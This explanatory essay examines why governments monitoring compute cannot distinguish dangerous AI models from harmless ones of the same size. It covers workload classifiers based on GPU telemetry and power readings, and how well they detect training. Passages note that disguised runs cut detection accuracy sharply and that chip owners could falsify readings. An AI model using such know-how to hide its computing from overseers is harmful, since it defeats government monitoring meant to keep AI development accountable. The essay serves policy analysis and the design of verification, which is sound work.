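# Telling dangerous AI models from harmless models of the same size when governments monitor compute

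## The question a regulator faces when it watches compute

Compute monitoring is the practice of tracking how much computing power goes into training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models, and who is using it. "Compute" here means both the computing work and the hardware that does it. Governments in several parts of the world have proposed or adopted rules for such monitoring, because the most capable models have needed enormous amounts of computing, which are hard to hide. Monitoring mostly records how much compute was used. That is at best a hint about what a regulator usually wants to know, which is whether the finished model could help somebody attack a computer network or make a biological weapon.

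Suppose two developers each rent 20,000 identical chips for 100 days. One trains a model that can break into computer networks with little human help. The other trains a model of the same size that translates documents well and is of no use to an attacker. The regulator has only usage data, which show how much hardware ran, for how long and for whom, but not what it computed. The entries for the two developers are almost identical. The regulator could infer that both had probably trained a model and that both runs were large. Unless a customer's name raised concern, it would have no reason to worry about one run more than the other.

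### What goes into a training run

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm measures the model's mistakes on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce them. This whole process is called a training run. It produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model and modify it. Running the model to get outputs is called inference, and it happens every time a user asks a chatbot a question.

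*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a vast and varied body of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower data or by rewarding good outputs, and typically needs much less compute. The report also finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. This makes it harder to judge a model's abilities from the size of its largest training run.

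Data, algorithms and compute do different jobs here. The data is what the model learns from. The algorithms, written down as code, fix the structure of the network and the method of adjusting its weights. Compute carries out the arithmetic, and the usual unit for counting it is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single basic step such as a multiplication. Anyone with the hardware records can estimate the size of a run:

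training compute ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

If each of the 20,000 chips in the example can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, a 100-day run uses about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This calculation doesn't involve the data or the code. The total is close to that of the largest runs of recent years. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarizes the expert survey, gives the survey's estimate that the largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

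### Who holds which information

The developer, the organisation that trains the model, knows nearly everything about it, including the data, code, settings, weights and its own test results. Some developers also own their hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues give Meta, Google and Amazon as examples in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They add that most other developers rent from a compute provider, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market outside China.

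A provider knows who its customer is and how the customer pays. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) adds that it also knows the number and type of chips in use, when they ran, and how much internet traffic passed through them. The provider may be unable to see more than that, by design. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal analysis in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, reviews what the three big providers promise. All three offer encryption, which customers can set up so that the provider has no access to their data. They also offer confidential computing, which processes data inside an isolated part of the hardware that the provider's own staff cannot read.

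The US government has the least information about advanced models. Sastry and colleagues write that it typically learned of a new one when the company announced it. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and share safety test results, but the next administration revoked it. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found that policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, especially those used only internally.

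Whether a developer rents its chips matters to a regulator because the provider keeps its own usage records, bills from them, and so has reason to keep them accurate. When a developer trains on its own chips, the usage records come from the company the regulator is trying to check.

### Why governments picked compute

A usage record contains little, but it is a better place to start than data, algorithms or finished weights. Those are all information, which can be copied at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one customer can use at a time.

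Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on four properties. Large-scale computing is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 top-end 2023-generation chips draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting networking, storage and cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. When the paper appeared in early 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre processors used in AI.

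Compute is also evidence about the model itself. By the same paper's figures, the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months from 2010 and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Developers kept spending because performance kept improving, following regular patterns known as "scaling laws". These laws predict performance on the training objective, such as guessing the next word in a text, but they are much less reliable for particular skills, which can appear suddenly. Sastry and colleagues therefore treat compute as a good high-level proxy for risk in general-purpose models at the frontier, but not necessarily for narrower capabilities. Legislators have still used this proxy, setting compute thresholds above which extra duties apply. Size seems a defensible reason to examine a training run more closely, despite some exceptions, but it was never meant to determine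 whether the model is dangerous.

### Two statements of the problem

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check that large training runs obey agreed rules. It argues that even a government that knows where all the relevant data centres are will find "no easily-observable difference" between a run meant to benefit society and a run meant to serve criminals. The two need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. A government that cannot tell harmful development from useful development may end up suppressing both. Shavit sees the beginnings of this in the American chip export controls of October 2022, which were justified partly by what buyers might do with the chips.

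Shavit frames the problem as a contest between a verifier, which wants to know whether a rule has been broken, and a prover, which wants to show that it has complied. The verifier might be a domestic regulator, a foreign government or an international body. The prover may be dishonest, but it will cheat only if it can still look compliant. The task is to find the smallest set of required actions that would let the verifier catch violations with high probability.

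Shavit cites uranium enrichment as a precedent. The same types of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or, when run for longer and in a different configuration, bomb material, and international inspectors have policed the boundary for half a century. This is encouraging evidence that institutions can enforce such a boundary, but it is less encouraging about whether regulators can detect one by measuring compute. Shavit describes the centrifuges as operating differently for the two uses. Two training runs, however, can match in duration and configuration and still produce very different models.

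Lu considers the same gap from the customer's perspective. If a government cannot tell from usage records whether a customer is building a model with dangerous capabilities or "a similarly-sized, but harmless, model", it may order the compute provider to hand over other data too. She says this could amount to a government backdoor into everything stored on the provider's platform, and she expects constitutional objections. She assumes that someone must access the underlying data to determine whether a model is being trained for malicious purposes.

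Lu takes the contrast between dangerous models and harmless ones of similar size from Heim and colleagues, who used it to make a different point, about specialised models that need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. A compute rule strict enough to restrain a dangerous model of that size would also restrain harmless ones. Heim and colleagues therefore object to excessive restriction, while Lu uses the same overlap in size to object to excessive surveillance. A government that examines models more closely to avoid restricting harmless ones would face Lu's objection.

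Lu's premise is debatable, though. Shavit's design is meant to let a verifier check rules about data, code and performance without the developer disclosing its confidential data or models. Whether that can work is an open engineering question, but the possibility means that even if usage records are not enough, the government may not need to read the data.

Shavit and Lu also blur the distinction between purpose and capability. Shavit contrasts social benefit with criminal misuse, which are purposes, while Lu writes of dangerous capabilities in one place and malicious purposes in another. The distinction matters for inspection because a security firm and a criminal gang might train a model to find software flaws from the same code and data, and even an inspector with complete access to the run could not tell which was which. Capability is a more promising target for a verifier because it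 belongs to the model itself, and someone with access to the model can test for it.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Discussions of compute monitoring often run three questions together:

- Is this a training run?
- How large is it?
- Is the resulting model dangerous?

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have made American compute providers report when foreign customers trained large AI models with capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity. A provider might reasonably expect to recognise a large training run, but, as Lu points out, the draft did not indicate how anyone would determine the model's capabilities, or who would do it.

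Recognising AI training from the outside is called workload classification, and there is fairly good evidence that it can work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used physical measurements of running processors to sort jobs into training, inference and non-AI computing, and were right 97 per cent of the time on models their classifier had not seen before. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The two papers may disagree less than they seem to, because Gargiulo and Kulp sampled ten million times a second, while the other paper considers the sustained high power draw of a large run. But Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier would not help a regulator identify dangerous models, because it puts the training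 of a cyberweapon and the training of a translator in the same category.

Size is the easiest of the three to establish, at least for a customer who isn't trying to hide it. Providers already count chip-hours for billing and can calculate size from them using the multiplication above. A customer can make this harder by splitting a project into pieces that each look small. Still, a customer whose total use falls far short of what a frontier model requires has probably not trained one from scratch on that provider's chips. But the customer could have trained a small specialised model, or used a little compute to modify a large model that somebody else trained.

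That leaves danger, on which neither of the other answers has much purchase.

### What "dangerous" means

A dangerous capability is one that could materially help someone cause severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual candidates: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge; psychological manipulation; deception; AI research; and unconstrained autonomy. Researchers have found that frontier language models already surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, and that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. The document also stresses that assessors have to work to bring out such capabilities, because they are broad and depend on context.

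Companies have tried to define the idea more precisely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's threshold for weapons, which is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold depends on how much the model adds to what such people could already do, so a verifier has to assess the users as well as the model.

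The definition also depends on safeguards. The same framework describes a capability threshold as a level at which risk rises meaningfully "if the model remains under the existing set of safeguards". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm and account for the conditions under which a developer releases the model. Developers create some safeguards through training, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, and add others, such as input and output filters, as software around the finished model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

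Release can undo much of this. If a developer publishes the weights, users can remove safeguards more easily, run the model where nobody is monitoring it, and keep it for good. Theft can have a similar effect. Shavit notes that once a large run has produced a model, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, a problem he says his scheme cannot solve. The same weights may therefore pose a modest risk behind a well-guarded service and a serious one on a public download site, even though the training run's compute record is the same in both cases.

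## What usage records and chip readings reveal

Compute providers have more information about customers' jobs than total chip-hours. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, asked how much a provider could learn about a job without opening the customer's code or data. They interviewed commercial providers, read published privacy policies, and sorted the available information by how directly it relates to the job.

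| Kind of information | Examples | Do providers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes |
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, the network linking them, hours in use | Yes |
| Readings for the whole cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Readings from inside each machine | How busy the processors and their memory are | Some do |
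| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No, usually by design |

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Billing records are the most reliable of these records, because a customer can give false details when opening an account but can hardly alter the provider's own count of the chips used.

According to Heim and colleagues, few customers in 2024 had a reason to rent tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a very fast network, so a request for them was already a sign of large-scale training. Once the job was running, the provider could look for other signs. In a large training run, the chips stay about equally busy throughout, the machines exchange data in regular patterns, and little data passes to or from the internet. A chatbot service is busier at some hours than at others and constantly exchanges messages with its users. Scientific simulations can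 keep chips busy too, but they usually need more precise number formats than AI does, and counters inside the chips can show which format a job uses.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers first record readings from known jobs on every set-up large enough to train a frontier model. A provider would then ask each customer who wants such a set-up what it is for, compare the readings with the answer, and look further into doubtful cases. They judge that this would probably work for large pre-training runs and for large-scale inference. Post-training is harder to classify because in reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards good outputs, the chips spend much of the run generating outputs, which is inference. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, so this difficulty matters more now than it did in 2024.

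### Estimating the size of a job

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of the chips in the opening example for 30 days, and the job again achieves 40 per cent of their top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The weak point in this estimate is utilisation, the share of the top speed that the job achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and how long they wait depends on software the provider can't see. Heim and colleagues assume 34 per cent in one example, which would lower the estimate here to 8.8 × 10²⁴. At 20 per cent it would be 5.2 × 10²⁴, and at 60 per cent it would be 1.6 × 10²⁵.

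A threefold spread doesn't matter when a job is a hundred times below a legal threshold, but it does when the job is close to one. If a rule applied from 10²⁵ FLOP, this job would reach the threshold at 38.6 per cent utilisation, and two competent engineers could disagree about whether the rule applied. The top speed is also somewhat uncertain, because many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

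A provider can replace the assumption with measurements. Heim and colleagues call the calculation above a theoretical estimate and contrast it with an empirical estimate, which uses hardware readings such as the number of instructions a chip has executed or the amount of data it has moved to and from memory. A provider that lacks those readings may be able to use power draw instead. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that every operation uses energy, so the total energy used limits the total number of operations. The paper treats it as an open question how tight that limit is when the operator may be dishonest.

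The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) ran the same matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and changed only the values in the matrices. Power draw varied by up to 67 per cent. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which reviews this experiment, reports that the chip drew 67 per cent more power with random values than with fixed ones and ran about 4 per cent slower, so each operation took roughly 1.74 times as much energy. A verifier therefore can't use a single rate to convert energy into FLOP, although the error is probably smaller in most cases because the matrices in real training are never as uniform as the fixed ones.

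Even a careful measurement by the provider covers everything the customer did on those chips. Developers run small experiments before a large run, restart runs that fail, test the resulting models and serve them to users. The 10²⁵ FLOP in the example could have gone into one model, ten models of 10²⁴ each, or no training at all. Heim and colleagues therefore treat the total as an upper bound on any single job. The strict bound is the figure at full speed, 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the 40 per cent was a guess. It doesn't cover work done on other chips.

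### Recognising training

To lower that bound, the provider needs to know how much of the total went into training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether the lowest-overhead readings available suffice for this. Nvidia's GPUs report nine basic quantities through a built-in software library: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction over the link to the rest of the computer. Taking these readings once a second does not measurably slow the job.

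Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. In 867 of these runs, the chips were training models, which ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights. In another 352, they were running inference. In the remaining 185, they were idle or doing other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

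Researchers cut each power recording into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as the average power, how much it fluctuated, and whether it rose and fell in a regular cycle. A random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer, then labelled each window as training or not. It labelled 98.2 per cent of all windows correctly, identified 98.9 per cent of the training windows, and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the others.

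The method works because training has a step that inference lacks. Both run a forward pass, in which the network processes an input to produce an output. Training then runs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much computation. Training therefore uses about three times as much computation per word as inference. The classifier still needs readings taken over time, because a single snapshot of the chip is not enough to tell the two apart. When Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of work other than training on one GPU model, 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

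A classifier also needs examples from the right kinds of hardware. One trained on eight GPU models scored at least 99.4 per cent on the ninth, while one trained only on a single consumer card often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, worse than a coin toss. The eight-model result is the relevant one for regulators, who could gather examples from many kinds of chip.

Even with a 3 per cent false-positive rate, most alarms can be false when few jobs are training. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. At the measured rates, the classifier would recognise about 99 of the 100 and also flag about 300 of the other 9,900, so three alarms in four would be false. Heim and colleagues worried that the 5 per cent error rate of earlier classifiers might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Providers can reduce false alarms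 by checking only customers with enough chips to train something large. They can also raise the confidence threshold for flagging a job, but the classifier would then miss more training.

On the hardest of the runs that Rahman and Tajdari deliberately disguised, accuracy fell to 43–87 per cent.

All these figures hold only if nobody can falsify the readings. That is fairly realistic when a customer rents chips, because the provider controls the underlying machine and can take the readings itself. When a developer owns the chips, its own software reports the readings, so the developer could falsify them unless tamper-resistant hardware protects them.

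Scale is the other large gap. The trials used at most eight GPUs at a time, all in one machine, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips across many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain recognisable because the machines have to exchange so much data. Their results give this some support, since the classifier did better on jobs spread over several GPUs than on single-GPU jobs, but they haven't tested it across machines. They used only Nvidia GPUs released since 2020, so the results may not carry over to chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei. They also left out some common data-centre work, including services that answer many users at once, and they don't list reinforcement learning among their kinds of training.

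### How much finer the readings can go

A verifier who distrusts a chip's own readings can measure its current from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded for five seconds at a time. The probe would belong to the verifier, so the operator's software could not rewrite its output. They tested language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and found that the weight update at the end of each training step stands out in the recording. Most of the useful signal lay below about 20,000 cycles a second. Keeping only one sample in 256 hardly changed how accurately they could sort jobs into training, inference and other work, so faster sampling soon stops helping with that task.

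*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a verifier that records a GPU's current while it does the work its operator has declared, and later flags anything that looks different. The declared work in the trial was inference and idling, and the verifier was given no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

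These results come from one GPU and a small network of 168 million weights, and the verifier needs access to the operator's hardware to make the first recording. A regulator concerned with dangerous models would also want to compare one training run with another. The declared work never included training, so Kimpson did not show that the method could tell a declared training run from an undeclared one of the same shape.

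Measuring further from the chips is less intrusive but loses detail. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter that records the power use of a whole data centre, and finds that it could detect training in which the chips work in step. But the meter responds to the repeating cycle of the work, so another job with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

### Architecture and subject matter

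Several research groups have gone beyond detecting training and identified the model's architecture, meaning the type, number and width of its layers. Architecture leaves traces because it determines the sizes of the matrices the chip multiplies. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told ten architectures apart with 95 per cent accuracy, using readings from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They caution that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software than a commercial provider would encounter.

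In a thesis, Motta (2026) ran small programs on the same GPU as the target job and recorded how long the programs' own operations took. A classifier used these timings to sort 30 models into five broad categories. Four were types of neural network, such as transformers, which underlie most language models, and diffusion networks, which mostly generate images. The fifth was cryptocurrency mining. On three consumer GPUs, the classifier scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It had to be retrained on data from each GPU to reach that score. Motta then tried to identify the model's family and, where possible, the exact model.

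*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a running model is at least, or at most, as large as its operator claims. The project's public code, sept-usc's *Wave*, uses counters inside the GPU to record quantities that depend on the model's dimensions, such as the bytes loaded while the model generates text. It then searches for a model that would break the claimed limit and still fit the readings. If it finds none, it accepts the claim. A customer could use this check to confirm that a cloud service is not secretly substituting a smaller model. With the present tool, the check is too slow for constant use, because collecting the counters adds between 1,200 and 5,300 per cent to the running time, according to Rahman and Tajdari. It also applies to inference, so it would not show a regulator what happened during training.

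Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that has extracted models' weights, as well as their architectures, from physical signals. But an article in Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers who design processors, concludes that no existing method can do this reliably for models with billions of weights. A verifier therefore can't expect to reconstruct a frontier model from these signals and test what it can do.

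Knowing a model's architecture helps a little in guessing what it is being trained to do. A diffusion model is more likely to generate images than to write attack code. But the two developers in the opening example, one training a model to attack computer networks and the other a model to translate, would probably both choose a transformer, and their architectures could be identical.

There is much less evidence on subject matter. The data a chip processes does affect its power draw, as the matrix experiments showed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes a later study, published in 2024 by Gregersen and colleagues, who varied the values in the matrices, how similar their bits were, and how many were zero. They found that power draw changed by up to nearly 40 per cent, while the average running time stayed the same to within microseconds.

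These experiments show that a chip's power draw depends partly on bit patterns, but not that those patterns differ by topic in a way power readings would reveal. In both sets of experiments, the researchers chose the numbers directly and made them very different. Documents about malware and documents about grammar both reach the chip as long lists of numbers, many documents at a time, and the experiments give no reason to think that one topic draws more power than the other.

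Physical signals can sometimes reveal the content a model is processing. Some language models use a design called mixture of experts, in which the model sends each fragment of text to a few of its many sub-networks. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed users' text from the pattern of those choices, which is a serious privacy problem. But the studies recovered text from a model in use, and they needed data on which sub-networks handled each fragment, which is far more detailed than a power reading taken once a second. Recovering one user's text is also a very different task from identifying the subject of the enormous dataset used in a training run.

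Rahman and Tajdari designed their classifier to answer the question "is this GPU training a model?" Like Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, it gives every kind of training the same label, so the 98.2 per cent does not measure whether it can recognise what the data is about or what the finished model can do. A suitable test would train one model on attack code and another on translations, using the same chips, architecture and settings, and see whether a classifier could tell the two sets of readings apart. Neither team ran that test. Even a perfect score on it would show only what a model had been trained on, and a regulator would still have to find out what the model could do.

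## Why two runs of the same size can differ in danger

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a standard model, two numbers give a good estimate of the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, which adds four. For a model with 100 billion weights and 17.3 trillion training tokens:

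6 × 10¹¹ × 1.73 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The 30-day job on 10,000 chips in the previous section came to the same total. The formula depends on the number of tokens but not on their content.

The figure of 6 operations per weight per token is only approximate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured about 8.3 in their own training runs, which is 39 per cent higher. Most of the difference came from their software recalculating some intermediate results to save memory, an engineering choice unrelated to subject matter.

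### Where the content comes in

Dangerous subject matter can be a tiny share of a model's training data. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models on general text plus four special collections: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language. Together the four were 1 per cent of the size of the general text, or about a quarter of a per cent each. These proportions give a sense of scale, but the researchers chose them, so they don't show how much virology a model needs to become dangerous.

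A quarter of a per cent of 17.3 trillion tokens is about 43 billion tokens. Deleting them would lower the compute by about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, and replacing them with the same amount of harmless text, such as gardening advice, would not change it. If a provider knows only that utilisation was between 20 and 60 per cent, the range of its compute estimate is about 400 times as wide as the reduction from deleting those tokens.

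The training objective, or what the algorithm rewards, has just as little effect on the compute total. Suppose one developer rewards a model for repairing software flaws and another rewards a model for exploiting them. Both models can make the same number of attempts, of the same length, on the same chips. Shavit lists properties of a run that an inspector could check, including whether the training text contains code for cybersecurity exploits and what fraction of the training steps used reinforcement learning. The compute total doesn't show these properties, so an inspector would look for them in the developer's records.

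Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on narrower data, used to add little to a model's total training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put it at around 1 per cent of pre-training compute in most cases. The highest figure they knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model substantially while adding little to the recorded compute use.

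That addition is no longer always small. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion weights, of which only 23.4 billion are active for any one token. The formula counts only the active weights, so pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. If each GPU averaged only 10¹⁴ operations a second, a tenth of the top speed in the 30-day example, this stage would have added 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A provider would certainly notice that much computing, but it wouldn't know which tasks earned the rewards. For Beam, those tasks included software engineering, mathematics and web search.

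Two models can even come from the same run. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, but with the safeguards lifted in some areas. It offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. No record of the training run could show which model a customer was using.

### What usage data are worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this gap precise. It is simplest to write in odds:

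odds of danger after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the run is dangerous, divided by the probability of seeing it if the run is harmless. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds that the run is dangerous. This is true of usage data when two runs differ only in content.

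In an invented example, a regulator knows of 40 large training runs of about the same size, 4 of which will produce dangerous models. Each run therefore has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. The regulator collects chip-hours, power readings and network traffic for all 40. If these look the same for dangerous and harmless runs, each run's chance stays at 10 per cent, however many more readings of the same sort the regulator collects. A workload classifier that is right 98 per cent of the time doesn't help either, because it would only confirm that the 40 jobs are training, which the regulator already knew.

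Suppose the regulator can test the finished models, and the test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of harmless ones (its specificity). On average it would flag 3.6 of the 4 dangerous models and 3.6 of the 36 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous. A cleared model has about a 1.2 per cent chance.

This test is not especially good, and half of the developers it flagged would have done nothing wrong. But a flag still greatly raises the odds that a developer has done something wrong, which no amount of usage data could do in this example.

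In practice, the ratio for usage data is probably close to 1 but not exactly 1. Developers of dangerous models might, for example, prefer certain providers or run their jobs in an unusual pattern. If such habits gave a ratio of 1.2, the chance that a run showing them is dangerous would rise from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

Size is evidence of danger when runs differ in size. A language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is much more likely to be good at hacking than one trained with 10²⁰. But the regulator in the example already used size to pick out the 40 large runs, so it can't use size again to choose among them.

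### Experiments that hold size fixed

The argument so far depends on the assumption that training data alone can make one model more dangerous than another of the same size. Several teams have tested this since 2025 by training matched models on different data.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list of specialised biological vocabulary. This "strong" filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. A "weak" filter relied on the same list, but in the final phase the researchers used a small language model to review the flagged documents and restored some.

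The researchers trained every model on 550 billion tokens. Filtering left less data, so the filtered models repeated a small part of it to reach the same total. Each run took about 3.14 × 10²² FLOP. Building and applying the most compute-intensive filter added 0.83 per cent to that, so a regulator looking only at compute would have judged the safer model to be very slightly larger.

To measure the difference, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original questions. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a second, harder version, the model rated each answer separately and could not compare the options.

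| Training data | Biothreat questions, options shown together | Biothreat questions, options rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

On the harder version, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing, while its general score fell by about half a point. The weakly filtered model's general score was higher than the unfiltered model's. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge when trained on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods could withstand.

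This is good evidence that two runs of the same size can produce models with different knowledge, but weaker evidence that the models can differ in danger. The runs used about a three-hundredth of the compute in the 10²⁵ example, and none of the models could have helped anyone much with a weapon. The questions test factual knowledge, not the ability to guide somebody through laboratory work. The filtered models also did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a user with the right documents could supply much of what the filter had removed.

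Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons included for one model and filtered out for the other. Filtering lowered the score on weapons-related questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Random guessing would again give 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's above-chance score. The team found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics or general science.

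One of Chen and colleagues' classifiers was the best at recognising harmful documents that a language model had written as test cases. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. The researchers had to know which documents mattered as well as have access to the data, and so would anyone trying to judge a run by reading its data.

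*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports the largest measured gap. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep medical knowledge out of them. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show any dangerous ability. They marked individual medical tokens instead of discarding whole documents. In one version, the model still received those tokens as input, but training ignored its errors in predicting them. In the other, a blank marker replaced each token. Both methods keep the text the same length, so the amount of computation barely changes.

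With the second method, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. It scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not do noticeably worse in other subjects. Anyone who estimated its medical knowledge from its training compute would have greatly overestimated it.

Rathi and Radford found that this gap grew as the models got larger. Roland and colleagues, mostly from the company AE Studio with two from Anthropic, found the same trend between 50 million and 5 billion weights. Their method also separates a run from the models it produces more thoroughly than filtering does. During training, it directs what the model learns from each of the four special subjects into a removable part of the network. Developers can keep or delete each part, so a single run gives 16 models with different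 knowledge. Deleting a part worked about as well as never training the model on that subject.

Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text on each subject, which does not directly measure whether they could do harm. A related project, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), also had to use a substitute for dangerous capabilities. Its models had at most 254 million weights, too few for meaningful results on tests of those capabilities, so it removed knowledge of Spanish and general biology instead.

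All of these experiments compare an ordinary model with one that is missing something. None of them compares a model trained to be as dangerous as possible with another trained using the same amount of compute. The measured gaps are therefore not an upper limit on how much two runs of the same size could differ in danger.

### Runs of similar size in different fields

Outside the laboratory, the clearest pairs come from different fields. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, reads and generates DNA. It has 40 billion weights according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, and its training dataset contains 8.85 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, according to NVIDIA. If each nucleotide counts as a token, one pass through the data takes about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Beam's pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one and a half times as much.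 A provider with a threefold uncertainty about utilisation couldn't be sure which run was larger.

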